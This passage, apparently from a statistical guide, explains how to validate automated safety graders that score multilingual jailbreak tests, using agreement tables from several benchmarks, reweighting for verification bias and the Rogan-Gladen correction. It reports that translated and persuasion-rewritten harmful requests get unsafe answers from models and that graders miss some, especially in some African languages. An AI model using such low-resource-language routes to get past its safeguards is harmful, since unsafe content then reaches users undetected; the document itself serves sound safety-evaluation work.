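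| Language | GPT-4.1 agreement | Gemini 3.5 agreement | Opus 5 agreement | Jailbroken, GPT-4.1 (543 prompts) | Jailbroken, human (50 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% | 17.1% | 24.5% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% | 23.7% | 26.5% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% | 23.2% | 35.0% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% | 21.4% | 48.0% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% | 20.5% | 50.0% |
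| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% | 20.5% | 31.5% |

The newer graders narrow the spread between languages from about 23 points to about 13, but part of the narrowing comes from doing worse in Swahili. The language with the highest agreement also changes, from Swahili with GPT-4.1 to Hausa with the other two. An error rate measured for one grader should therefore not be applied to its replacement, even if the replacement is better on average.

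Agreement also depends on the tested model. In Igbo, GPT-4.1 matched the human label on 72.3% of GPT-5.2's responses but only 44.9% of GPT-4o's. This gap is larger than the one between Amharic and Swahili. According to the annotators, GPT-5.2 refused about half of the Igbo requests and GPT-4o almost none. A plain refusal is probably easier to recognize than a muddled attempt to answer.

These agreement figures are of little use for estimating Se and Sp, because they cover three labels and an unsafe rate needs only two. If the grader labels a response "deflected" and the annotators label it "refused", they disagree, but neither label counts as unsafe. In Amharic, the annotators labelled 63% of responses "deflected", and the grader disagreed with them on 43% of responses. Depending on how much of that disagreement is between "deflected" and "refused", the share of responses wrongly marked as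 jailbroken or not jailbroken could be anything from zero to 43%. Akinode and colleagues have released the human labels, so anyone who matches them to the grader's verdicts can calculate Se and Sp for each language.

Until someone does, the last two columns offer a rough check. The unsafe-response rates based on GPT-4.1's grades are similar across the six languages, ranging from 17% to 24%, but those based on human labels range from 24.5% to 50%. Igbo's rate is slightly higher than Hausa's under GPT-4.1's grades but 23.5 points lower under the human labels.

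The two columns cover different prompts, and the 50 used for validation may be harder than average. This probably explains part of the 29.5-point shortfall in Hausa. Total disagreement there is 30.5%, so grader error could explain the whole shortfall only if nearly every disagreement were a miss. But the 50 prompts were the same in every language, so harder prompts should have raised the human rate in all six. It is not obvious why they would raise it by 30 points in Hausa and by 3 in Igbo.

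GPT-4.1 probably missed many more jailbroken responses in Hausa and Chichewa than in Igbo. Each language had its own team of three annotators, so the Hausa and Chichewa teams may instead have been stricter. Either way, agreement is a poor guide to bias. Hausa has the second-highest agreement with GPT-4.1 and the largest shortfall, while Igbo has the second-lowest agreement and the smallest shortfall.

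Akinode and colleagues suggest that graders do badly in Amharic because language models process its script, Ge'ez, inefficiently. Amharic is the only one of the six languages with a non-Latin script, so their data cannot separate the effect of the script from anything else unusual about the language. The annotators also split unusually often in Amharic, with all three choosing different labels for 36 of the 250 responses, compared with 4 in Igbo and 10 in Swahili. The agreement figures leave these ties out, so the Amharic figure covers only the clearer cases, yet it is still the lowest for all three graders. The annotators also had the advantage of seeing the English original of each prompt, which the graders did not see.

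### When a study publishes only two totals

Some studies report two unsafe rates for the same responses, one from people and one from the grader. The grader's rate minus the human rate is the error in the flagged rate. This is more useful than a discrepancy rate because it shows whether the flagged rate is too high or too low, but it leaves out false positives and false negatives that cancel each other out.

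*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) rewrote harmful requests using persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, and translated them into four Indian languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. Two native speakers per language scored 100 responses on the same scale.

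| Language | Human | Grader | Difference | Highest possible specificity | Grader, full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 80% | 88% | +8 | 0.60 | 66.4% |
| Hindi | 49% | 54% | +5 | 0.90 | 72.3% |
| Marathi | 71% | 78% | +7 | 0.76 | 66.5% |
| Punjabi | 68% | 72% | +4 | 0.88 | 58.6% |

Mondal and colleagues describe the grader as closely aligned with human judgment, but it overestimated the attack success rate by similar amounts in all four languages, the opposite of what happened in Japanese.

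Two totals also put a ceiling on specificity. If the grader flags more responses than are truly unsafe, at least the excess must be false positives, so

Sp ≤ (1 − p) / (1 − θ)

In Bengali, the annotators judged only 20 of the 100 responses safe, and the grader must have flagged at least 8 of those 20. Its specificity in that sample was therefore 0.60 at most. In Hindi there were 51 safe responses and at least 5 false flags, which gives a ceiling of 0.90. (When the grader flags too few responses, the same reasoning gives a ceiling on sensitivity, Se ≤ p/θ.)

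An eight-point overestimate may matter little in a test where 80% of responses are unsafe, but the same specificity would make the estimate badly wrong in a test where almost every response is safe. Specificity would probably be higher in that test, because the safe responses in this sample include many borderline ones, such as those with a score of 3, which partly go along with the request but still count as safe.

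These samples are too small to show whether the grader's bias differs between the four languages. The largest difference is between Bengali, at +8 points, and Punjabi, at +4. Even if the grader missed no unsafe responses in either language, the 95% interval for that four-point difference would run from about −3 to +11. It would be wider if the grader had missed some and these misses had offset false flags. The grader's specificity might well differ between languages, since 0.60 and 0.90 are far apart, but both figures are upper bounds, and the true value for Hindi could be much lower than 0.90.

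The last column of the table shows another problem. Mondal and colleagues say they chose the 100 responses at random. In a random sample of that size, the grader's rate should usually be within nine or ten points of its rate in the full test, but it is 22 points higher in the Bengali sample and 18 points lower in the Hindi sample. Hindi has the highest attack success rate of the four languages in the full test and the lowest in the sample. Chance is very unlikely to explain these differences, so the sampled responses probably came from a different mix of models or prompts. Error rates from such a sample may not apply to the full-test results they are supposed to validate.

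### What a high kappa can hide

Mondal and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa. For Punjabi it is 1.00, which means the grader and the annotators agreed on every response. Yet the Punjabi attack success rate is four points higher when calculated from the grader's labels than from the annotators' labels.

Both figures can be right because kappa counts a response as unsafe if it scores 3 or more, while the attack success rate uses a cutoff of 4. If both figures describe the same 100 responses, the grader and the annotators agreed perfectly about which ones scored at least 3, but the grader gave a 4 or 5 to at least four responses that the annotators scored as 3. The kappa validates the rate of responses scoring 3 or more, which the study does not publish.

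Even with the right cutoff, kappa leaves a lot of room for bias. Two languages could both have the kappa of about 0.64 that Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found in IndicSafe, with safe and unsafe as the only labels, and errors like these:

- In the first, 50 of 250 responses are unsafe. The grader catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 29 safe ones, so its flagged rate is 29.6%.
- In the second, 50 of 250 are also unsafe. The grader catches 29 of them and wrongly flags 4 safe ones, so its flagged rate is 13.2%.

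The true unsafe-response rate is 20% in both languages, but the flagged rates differ by 16 points. A reader could not detect this gap from the kappas.

Kappa is better for detecting a grader that barely works. The binary kappas for the four Indian languages range from 0.81 to 1.00, so Gemini 2.5 Flash can clearly tell most harmful responses from harmless ones in all four. None of these languages is normally written in the Latin alphabet, so the kappas are also some evidence that non-Latin scripts don't in general cause poor grading.

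### Error rates pooled across languages

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on harmful requests in English and Hausa, phrased in the past, present or future tense or with a more complicated time frame. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 1,440 responses and marked 64.8% of them unsafe. Two experts then labeled a random sample of 270. Said and Sani report a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, but they pool the two languages, so the rates don't show whether the grader's errors differ between English and Hausa.

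By the usual definitions, these would mean that the grader wrongly flagged 3.7% of the safe responses and missed 9.6% of the unsafe ones, so that Sp = 0.96 and Se = 0.90. But 3.7% and 9.6% are also exactly what 10 and 26 responses come to as shares of all 270, which suggests that the study divided by the whole sample. If the grader flagged 64.8% of the sample, as it did of the full test, the table looks like this:

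| | Human label: unsafe | Human label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | 165 | 10 | 175 |
| Grader: safe | 26 | 69 | 95 |
| Total | 191 | 79 | 270 |

Sensitivity is then 165/191, or 0.86, and specificity is 69/79, or 0.87. Precision is about 94%. The grader wrongly flagged 12.7% of safe responses, more than three times the reported "false positive rate" of 3.7%. Using 3.7% in a correction formula would greatly overstate the grader's specificity.

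The grader missed more responses than it wrongly flagged, so the flagged rate for the test as a whole (64.8% in the rebuilt table) is lower than the true rate (70.7%). But with these values of Se and Sp, the grader overestimates the rate when the true rate is below about 48%, so a published attack rate is not necessarily a lower bound.

Some of the study's most interesting results are below this threshold. When Claude 4.5 Opus received requests in Hausa about the future, the grader marked 23.3% of its responses unsafe, the lowest rate in the study. With the rebuilt error rates, the true rate is about 14%. On that estimate, the published figure is an upper bound rather than a lower one, and the study understates the difference between the safest and least safe conditions. If the reported rates follow the usual definitions, the threshold is lower, about 28%, but 23.3% is still below it.

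The pooled figures are least helpful for comparing English and Hausa. Said and Sani found that Claude was safer in Hausa, with 55.4% of responses marked unsafe against 62.9% in English, and they attribute this to the model refusing more when it is uncertain. A difference in the grader's sensitivity would explain the gap equally well. If Claude's true unsafe rate were 63% in both languages, and the grader's specificity were 0.87 in both but its sensitivity were 0.92 in English and 0.80 in Hausa, the flagged rates would be almost exactly the published ones. If the sample of 270 was split evenly between the languages, there would be about 7 misses in English and 19 in Hausa, which add up to the same 26.

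No direct evidence shows that the misses were split this way, but GPT-4.1's low count of jailbroken Hausa responses in *TukaBench* makes it plausible that graders miss more in Hausa. As a second check, Said and Sani had GPT-4o regrade 150 responses, but this cannot settle the question because GPT-4o may have the same weakness in Hausa. The experts' labels could answer much of the question if the study reported their counts by language.

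## Drawing and labeling a validation sample in each language

Few published studies give a grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) in each language, so most testers have to estimate both from their own validation sample. They can estimate different quantities depending on how they choose the responses, and the meaning of "unsafe" in the result depends on how people label them.

### Which responses to label

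The simplest design is to draw a random sample of the test's own responses in each language. The tester can calculate Se, Sp, precision and the true unsafe rate θ directly from the two-by-two table. The drawback is that most of the labels go to safe responses. In Language B of the running example, where θ is 10%, Se is 0.80 and Sp is 0.90, a random sample of 200 responses contains about 20 unsafe ones, of which the grader has missed only about four.

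Some evaluators instead label fixed numbers of flagged and unflagged items. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) checked an automatic scanner this way because real violations were rare, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. Reaching the target of 100 confirmed violations was still difficult, and the confidence intervals for sensitivity were wide.

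This design directly measures precision and the share of unflagged responses that are unsafe. According to the medical paper *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, such predictive values stay unbiased when selection for checking depends only on the test result. Estimating sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) takes an extra step.

A tester can also add responses to the sample that are likely to be unsafe, for example from a version of the model without safety training. This gives the right Se and Sp if the added responses resemble the unsafe ones in the test. They may not, because a model without safety training tends to comply openly, and graders catch open compliance more easily.

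Using an existing benchmark avoids the labeling, but the grader's error rates are then measured on the benchmark's responses. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides labeled requests and responses in 13 language settings. Its unsafe responses come from one small model, Qwen3-8B. Both the safe and unsafe responses are deliberately borderline, so a grader makes more errors on them than it would on ordinary responses. Five language models supplied the labels, and the benchmark drops any item on which fewer than four agreed, which lowers the measured error rate. The net result could be an error rate that is either too high or too low for ordinary responses.

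| Design | Measures directly | What the rest requires |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the test | Se, Sp, precision, θ | Nothing more, but unsafe responses are few |
| Fixed numbers of flagged and unflagged responses | Precision; unsafe share of unflagged responses | Reweighting to get Se, Sp and θ |
| Sample enriched with unsafe responses | Se and Sp, if the added responses resemble the test's | The test's own flagged rate, to get precision and θ |
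| Existing benchmark | Se and Sp on the benchmark's responses | The assumption that the grader errs equally often on the tested model |

When a test covers several models, the tester must also decide how to divide the labels among them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) took 15 items from each of nine models so that no single model would dominate the check on its grader. An equal split is sensible for judging the grader overall, but correcting one model's rate requires enough labels on that model's responses, because agreement in African languages varied widely between models.

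### Why a balanced sample gives the wrong Se and Sp

The commonest mistake is to label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses and then treat the result as an ordinary two-by-two table. In Language B, a test of 1,000 responses has 170 flagged ones, of which 80 are unsafe, and 830 unflagged ones, of which 20 are unsafe. Labeling 100 of each gives, on average:

| Language B | Human label: unsafe | Human label: safe | Labeled | In the test |
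|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | 47.1 | 52.9 | 100 | 170 |
| Grader: safe | 2.4 | 97.6 | 100 | 830 |

If we calculate down the columns, Se appears to be 47.1/49.5, or 0.95, when its true value is 0.80, and Sp appears to be 97.6/150.5, or 0.65, when its true value is 0.90. The sample includes 59% of the flagged responses but 12% of the unflagged ones, so it contains most of the grader's false positives and few of its misses.

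The grader in Language B flagged 17% of responses, so its specificity can't be 0.65. The flagged rate has to lie between 1 − Sp and Se, which means a grader with that specificity would flag at least 35% of responses even if the model never responded unsafely.

The distortion also depends on the unsafe rate, so a grader's error rates can look very different in two languages when they are identical. If the grader had the same sensitivity and specificity in another language where 30% of responses are unsafe, a balanced sample would give an apparent sensitivity of 0.90 and an apparent specificity of 0.80.

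Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to people who screened positive. Many studies have overlooked it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### Reweighting the sample

Scaling each row of the table back to its size in the full test corrects this. Of the 170 flagged responses, 47.1% are unsafe, which gives 80 true positives and 90 false positives. Of the 830 unflagged responses, 2.4% are unsafe, which gives 20 misses and 810 true negatives. Se is then 80/100 and Sp is 810/900, which are the correct values.

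In symbols, let v be the precision and u the unsafe share of unflagged responses, both measured in the sample, and let p be the flagged rate in the full test. Then

Se = p·v / [p·v + (1 − p)·u]

Sp = (1 − p)(1 − u) / [(1 − p)(1 − u) + p(1 − v)]

The denominator of the first formula is θ, the true unsafe rate, so this design also estimates that rate without using Se and Sp. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted average to estimate how often a model is correct, grouping answers by the model's stated confidence. Random sampling within each group and weighting by group size make the estimate valid, even if the confidence scores are poor.

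Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the correction for sensitivity and specificity in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with 500 hypothetical patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Using only the patients with biopsies, the scan seems to have a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Reweighting those patients to represent all 500 gives 57% and 91%.

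The method assumes that, among responses with the same verdict, which ones get labeled does not depend on whether they are unsafe. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, apply the method to a prostate cancer study that used three screening tests. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, and he had it because a computer system had spotted a lesion. No formula can estimate the number of missed cancers from one man chosen because of a suspicious scan. The paper repeats the advice to verify a random share of people who test negative. Similarly, in a grader study, people should label a random sample of unflagged responses rather than the ones that look suspicious.

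Reweighting also magnifies chance. Suppose that annotators find 47 unsafe responses among the 100 flagged ones in Language B. The estimate of sensitivity then depends heavily on how many they find among the 100 unflagged ones:

| Unsafe responses found among 100 unflagged | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated Se | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Estimated θ | 8.0% | 8.8% | 9.7% | 10.5% | 12.1% |

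On average, a sample would contain 2.4 unsafe responses that the grader missed, and about one sample in eleven would contain none. Counts this small make corrected estimates unstable. In Cronin and Vickers's example, corrected sensitivity rises from 57% to 100% as the number of missed cancers in the sample falls from five to zero. Labeling more unflagged responses than flagged ones reduces the problem.

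A published multilingual test shows how reweighting can change a conclusion. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to refuse harmful requests and tested them on MultiJail, a benchmark with 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. GPT-4o graded the responses, and people labeled 300 of them to check its grading. GPT-4o had marked exactly 150 of these unsafe, but only about 15% of responses in the full test, so the sample was presumably chosen to include equal numbers of safe and unsafe verdicts. The annotators marked 136 unsafe, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o grades more harshly than people do.

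That is true of the sample but may not be true of the full test. If GPT-4o missed four unsafe responses among the 150 it marked safe, it must have wrongly flagged 18 of the other 150 to leave a net difference of 14. In the full test, where flagged responses are much rarer, the wrong flags would amount to about 1.8% of all responses and the misses to about 2.3%, so GPT-4o's overall unsafe rate would be slightly too low.

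### Who labels, and what they can see

Native speakers should label the responses in the original language. Zhang and colleagues had fluent speakers label responses in the widely used languages, but for the others they machine-translated the responses into English and had people label the translations. Translation can turn garbled text into fluent English, or lose the slang that made a response harmful. Translating only some of the languages also means the reference standard differs between languages, so a gap in human-labeled rates could come from the translation system alone.

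The procedure Akinode and colleagues used for *TukaBench* is a better example to follow. Each language had three annotators who had not helped translate the prompts. They used the grader's definitions word for word, with three worked examples of each label. At $0.20 per label, three labels on each of 250 responses cost $150 per language.

Annotators need to label flagged and unflagged responses by the same procedure. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A tester would risk the same error by having three annotators label each flagged response but only one look quickly at each unflagged response.

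Annotators should also work without knowing the grader's verdict. In the joint exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, annotators could see the grader's verdict and written reasons. They also had to explain any disagreement, so agreeing took less work.

For example, suppose that annotators in Language B defer to the grader a quarter of the time when they would otherwise have disagreed with it. Per 1,000 responses, they label 22.5 of the 90 false positives as unsafe and 5 of the 20 misses as safe. Agreement rises from 89% to 92%, Se from 0.80 to 0.87 and Sp from 0.90 to 0.92. The human-labeled unsafe rate rises from 10% to 11.8%, closer to the flagged rate of 17%.

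A correction based on these labels can only recover the 11.8%, not the true 10%. In Language A, where the grader makes fewer mistakes, the same deference to the grader raises the human-labeled rate only from 10% to 10.2%. The corrected gap is therefore about 1.6 points, although the true gap is zero. In general, if annotators in both languages defer to the grader in a fraction d of the cases where they would otherwise disagree with it, the corrected gap is d times the flagged gap plus (1 − d) times the true gap.

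Preventing this takes little effort. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, a script chose the items, and the experts' sheets omitted the grader's label and the model's name. Flagged and unflagged responses should also appear in random order. Rechecking only the responses on which the human and the grader disagree brings the bias back, because a second look at those can only increase agreement.

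The written definition of "unsafe" must settle borderline cases before labeling starts. In *TukaBench*, a response counts as jailbroken only if it substantially does what the harmful request asked. Zhang and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o also count a response as unsafe if it "directly responds to the unsafe query". A vague but willing answer could be safe under the first definition but unsafe under the second. Vij and colleagues ask for clearer guidance on whether a detailed factual description of a crime counts as enabling it.

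The definition also has to specify whose law applies. The Cantonese team in the joint exercise judged responses by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright, so a prompt meant to test for copyright violation became harmless. *BABELSAFE* takes its rules from national regulations and proposals, so its rules differ by language, with 157 for Chinese and 10 for Turkish. Local rules may suit a developer who wants to comply with them, but a gap in unsafe-response rates between languages then reflects the rules as well as the model.

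### Responses that are neither harmful nor refusals

When a harmful request is in a less widely spoken language, models often give an irrelevant or incoherent response. *TukaBench* labels these responses "deflected", and Zhang and colleagues call them "invalid". Including them in the denominator of the unsafe-response rate, or leaving them out, can change which language looks safer.

Akinode and colleagues' human labels for five models show how much can depend on this choice:

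| Human labels | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Refused | 15.2% | 61.6% |
| Deflected | 63.2% | 9.2% |
| Jailbroken, as a share of responses that were not deflected | 58.7% | 32.2% |

Amharic looks safer than Swahili when all responses are counted, but much less safe when deflected responses are excluded. The models rarely refused in Amharic and mostly failed to give a relevant answer.

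MultiJail gives a similar result. These are GPT-4o's labels for responses from Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| GPT-4o labels | Javanese | Italian | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 33 | 52 | 129 |
| Safe | 163 | 257 | 88 |
| Invalid | 139 | 6 | 94 |
| Unsafe share of all responses | 9.9% | 16.5% | 41.5% |
| Unsafe share of valid responses | 16.8% | 16.8% | 59.4% |

Javanese is either nearly seven points safer than Italian or exactly as safe. (The Javanese counts add up to 335, though the benchmark has only 315 prompts per language, so its percentages may be slightly off.)

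The share of all responses that are harmful measures how often a harmful request in that language currently gets a harmful response. The share of valid responses that are harmful comes closer to measuring how the model behaves when it understands the request, although the requests it understands in Javanese may be the simpler ones.

If a model's unsafe-response rate is low because the model doesn't understand the prompts, the rate may rise in later versions. On one set of Amharic prompts, Grok-4.3 deflected less often than Grok-3 (27% against 50%), but GPT-4.1 marked more of Grok-4.3's responses as jailbroken (18% against 13%). Akinode and colleagues suggest that better comprehension can turn deflections into harmful answers, and they recommend reporting the deflection and jailbreak rates together.

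Annotators therefore need a third label besides "safe" and "unsafe", even if the final analysis uses only those two. Vij and colleagues added a "not applicable" label during their exercise and recommend more specific labels for invented content, off-topic answers, gibberish and mixed languages. For the two-by-two table, the simplest rule is to count every response not labeled unsafe as safe, in both the human labels and the grader's.

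Leaving invalid responses out is harder, because the grader also makes mistakes about which responses are invalid. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same MultiJail responses and marked 111 of the Javanese ones invalid instead of 139, and 46 unsafe instead of 33. The unsafe rate among valid responses is then 20.5% in Javanese and 17.9% in Italian, so the tie disappears. A tester who wants this rate should use human labels to correct both its numerator and its denominator. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* handles a medical test's inconclusive results by giving "suspect" results their own row and reweighting that row separately. The same approach would work for a grader with three labels.

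### When human labels err unequally

Every correction in this field recovers the rate that the human annotators would have found by labeling the whole test. If annotators in one language are stricter or more careless than in another, the corrected gap between the two languages' rates will include that difference.

The flagged-rate equation applies to people as well as graders. Suppose the annotators have a sensitivity of 0.95 in both languages, measured against what a careful panel would decide, but a specificity of 0.99 in A and 0.94 in B. If the true unsafe rate is 10% in both, their labels give

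- in A, 0.95 × 10% + 0.01 × 90% = 10.4%
- in B, 0.95 × 10% + 0.06 × 90% = 14.9%

In the running example, the grader flagged 10.8% of responses in one language and 17.0% in the other. A perfect correction would reduce the false gap from 6.2 points to 4.5, and having these annotators label more responses would not remove the remaining 4.5 points.

There is little direct evidence on how much human labeling errors differ between languages. Vij and colleagues examined cases where a response in another language received a different verdict from the English one. They attribute over 80% of these mismatches to real differences in content. The rest, less than a fifth, could come from the annotators.

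Zhao and colleagues recruited people whose first or primary language matched the text and asked them whether each item broke a given rule. The table shows, by language, how often individual judgments matched the benchmark's labels for responses and for the simplest type of request. Each figure is based on 20 items with ten judgments per item.

| Language setting | Responses | Simple requests |
|---|---|---|
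| Chinese | 75.0% | 91.5% |
| English | 74.5% | 91.0% |
| Portuguese | 74.5% | 87.0% |
| Dutch | 74.0% | 88.5% |
| German | 73.5% | 86.0% |
| Spanish | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Turkish | 73.0% | 85.5% |
| Arabic | 72.5% | 90.5% |
| French (Canada) | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| Korean | 71.5% | 86.5% |
| French | 71.0% | 89.5% |
| Japanese | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Italian | 69.5% | 88.5% |
| Average | 72.6% | 88.1% |

Agreement depended much more on the type of item than on the language. Even if all 200 judgments behind a response figure were independent, its margin of error would be about six points either way, so the 5.5-point spread between Chinese and Italian could easily be chance. Human error rates could still differ between languages, though. In a sample split evenly between safe and unsafe responses, the difference in human specificity that created the 4.5-point false gap would change agreement by only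 2.5 points. The benchmark's labels also come from language models, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a human mistake. Arabic is the only African language among the 13 settings.

Taking the majority label of the ten annotators raises agreement on responses from 72.6% to 82.7%. It is therefore worth paying for several annotators per item, because a majority vote removes much of the random error. Removing a bias that all the annotators in one language share requires a comparison across languages.

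To make that comparison, the tester can have every language team label translations of the same responses. Because the content is the same, a difference in the teams' unsafe rates must come from their standards or from the translation. The tester should include plenty of clearly safe responses, because human specificity matters most when unsafe responses are rare. At the error rates above, annotators would wrongly mark about one of 100 safe responses as unsafe in Language A and six in Language B, a suggestive but not conclusive difference. The tester also cannot use translated responses to find problems with slang or local references that occur only in the original language.

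Another check is to have bilingual annotators label responses in both languages, so that their personal strictness affects both rates. Comparing their labels with those of each language's regular team on the same responses also shows whether one team is stricter than the other.

Adjudication, in which a senior reviewer or panel settles disputed labels, helps only if it follows one standard across languages. The translators for *TukaBench* had a separate chat channel and list of answered questions for each language. Annotators who worked this way could gradually adopt different rules in each language, so a labeling project needs a single record of decisions for all of them. The panel should settle split votes, because dropping them removes the hardest cases and makes the grader look more accurate. It should also review a random sample of unanimous labels in each language, because a team that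 shares a mistaken standard will rarely disagree about it.

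## Correcting one language's rate with the Rogan-Gladen estimator

Once a tester has estimated sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) in a language, correcting the flagged rate takes one line of arithmetic. Calculating the corrected rate's margin of error takes longer. With 200 human labels, that margin can exceed eight percentage points in a single language.

### Solving for the true rate

The flagged-rate equation, p = J·θ + (1 − Sp), predicts the flagged rate from the true unsafe rate. A tester knows p and wants θ. Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by J gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

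θ̂ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The hat marks θ̂ as an estimate. Subtracting 1 − Sp removes the flags the grader would raise even if every response were safe, and dividing by J reverses the shrinkage.

In Language B of the running example, the grader flags 170 of 1,000 test responses. Suppose that annotators have also labeled a validation sample of 100 unsafe and 100 safe responses, and that the grader was right about 80 of the unsafe ones and 90 of the safe ones. Then

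θ̂ = (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70 = 10%

In Language A, the grader flags 108 of 1,000 responses and correctly classifies 90 of 100 unsafe and 98 of 100 safe validation responses. The corrected rate is 0.088/0.88, which is also 10%, so the false gap of 6.2 points disappears. The validation counts in this example match the grader's true error rates exactly, which rarely happens in a real sample.

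The estimator requires J to be above zero. If J is zero, the formula divides by zero. Edwards and colleagues note that the formula still works when J is negative, since a grader that is reliably wrong is informative. In a safety test, though, a negative J more likely means someone mixed up the labels, for example by counting "safe" as positive in one file and "unsafe" as positive in another.

The estimator also assumes that the grader has the same Se and Sp on the test responses as in the validation sample. The unsafe share can differ between the two, as it does here, provided the responses are similar in kind. Suppose the validation sample in B contained too many borderline safe responses, and the grader's true specificity on the test was 0.93. The grader would then flag 14.3% of the test responses, and correcting with 0.90 would give 6.1% instead of 10%. If the specificity of 0.90 were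 right but we used a sensitivity of 0.95 instead of the true 0.80, the error would be smaller, with an estimate of 8.2%.

Edwards and colleagues suggest that the largest barrier to using the estimator may be a lack of suitable information about Se and Sp. A tester without a validation sample can still try a range of plausible values and report how the corrected rate changes. They can leave out any values for which the flagged rate is not between 1 − Sp and Se.

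### The margin of error

The corrected rate depends on three estimates: the flagged rate from the test set, Sp from the safe validation responses and Se from the unsafe ones. The delta method, a standard approximation, combines their uncertainties by asking how much θ̂ moves when each input moves a little. A one-point increase in p raises θ̂ by 1/J points. A one-point increase in Sp raises it by (1 − θ)/J points, and a one-point increase in Se lowers it by θ/J points. Squaring these factors, multiplying each by the variance of its input and adding up gives

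Var(θ̂) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ̂)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + θ̂²·Se(1 − Se)/m1] / J²

where n is the number of test responses, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of safe and unsafe validation responses. In Language B, the three terms in the brackets are

- flagged rate: 0.17 × 0.83 / 1,000 = 0.000141
- specificity: 0.90² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 100 = 0.000729
- sensitivity: 0.10² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 100 = 0.000016

The terms add up to 0.000886. Dividing by J², which is 0.49, gives a variance of 0.00181 and a standard error of about 4.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 1.7% to 18.3%.

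Specificity contributes 82% of that variance, because nine tenths of the responses are safe and specificity is estimated from only 100 labels. Running more prompts would hardly help, since even an unlimited test set would only reduce the margin from 8.3 points to 7.6. Language A has a much narrower interval with the same number of labels, because its grader rarely flags safe responses.

| | Language A | Language B |
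|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the test | 108 of 1,000 | 170 of 1,000 |
| Unsafe validation responses graded correctly | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Safe validation responses graded correctly | 98 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Corrected rate | 10% | 10% |
| Variance from the flagged rate | 36% | 16% |
| Variance from specificity | 60% | 82% |
| Variance from sensitivity | 3% | 2% |
| Margin of error (95%) | ±3.6 points | ±8.3 points |
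| 95% interval | 6.4% to 13.6% | 1.7% to 18.3% |

If the m validation responses are drawn at random, m0 is about (1 − θ)m and m1 is about θm. The last two terms in the brackets then simplify to [(1 − θ)·Sp(1 − Sp) + θ·Se(1 − Se)]/m, the form that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* uses.

An online calculator from the epidemiology company Ausvet corrects prevalence with the Rogan-Gladen formula but leaves the validation terms out of its confidence limits, which tre 

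at sensitivity and specificity as exactly known. For Language B, that assumption would shrink the margin from 8.3 points to 3.3. The assumption is reasonable for a medical test validated on many thousands of people, but not for a grader checked on 200 responses.

### An interval for small validation samples

The delta-method interval can be badly wrong when a validation count is close to zero. In Language A, the grader wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, so about 13% of validation samples with 100 safe responses would contain no false flags. In those samples, the estimated specificity would be 1 and its term in the variance formula would be 0, as if the tester were certain that the grader never flags a safe response. The corrected rate would be 12%, with an interval of only 9.7% to 14.3%.

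Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in a veterinary journal in 2014. It adds one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each half of the validation sample. It also adds about 1.92 flagged and 1.92 unflagged responses to the test, half of z² each, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The adjusted inputs are

- Sp′ = (safe responses graded correctly + 1) / (m0 + 2)
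- Se′ = (unsafe responses graded correctly + 1) / (m1 + 2)
- p′ = (flagged responses + 1.92) / (n + 3.84)

Putting these into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an adjusted rate θ′. The method then shifts the center of the interval by

d = 2z²·[θ′·Se′(1 − Se′)/(m1 + 2) − (1 − θ′)·Sp′(1 − Sp′)/(m0 + 2)]

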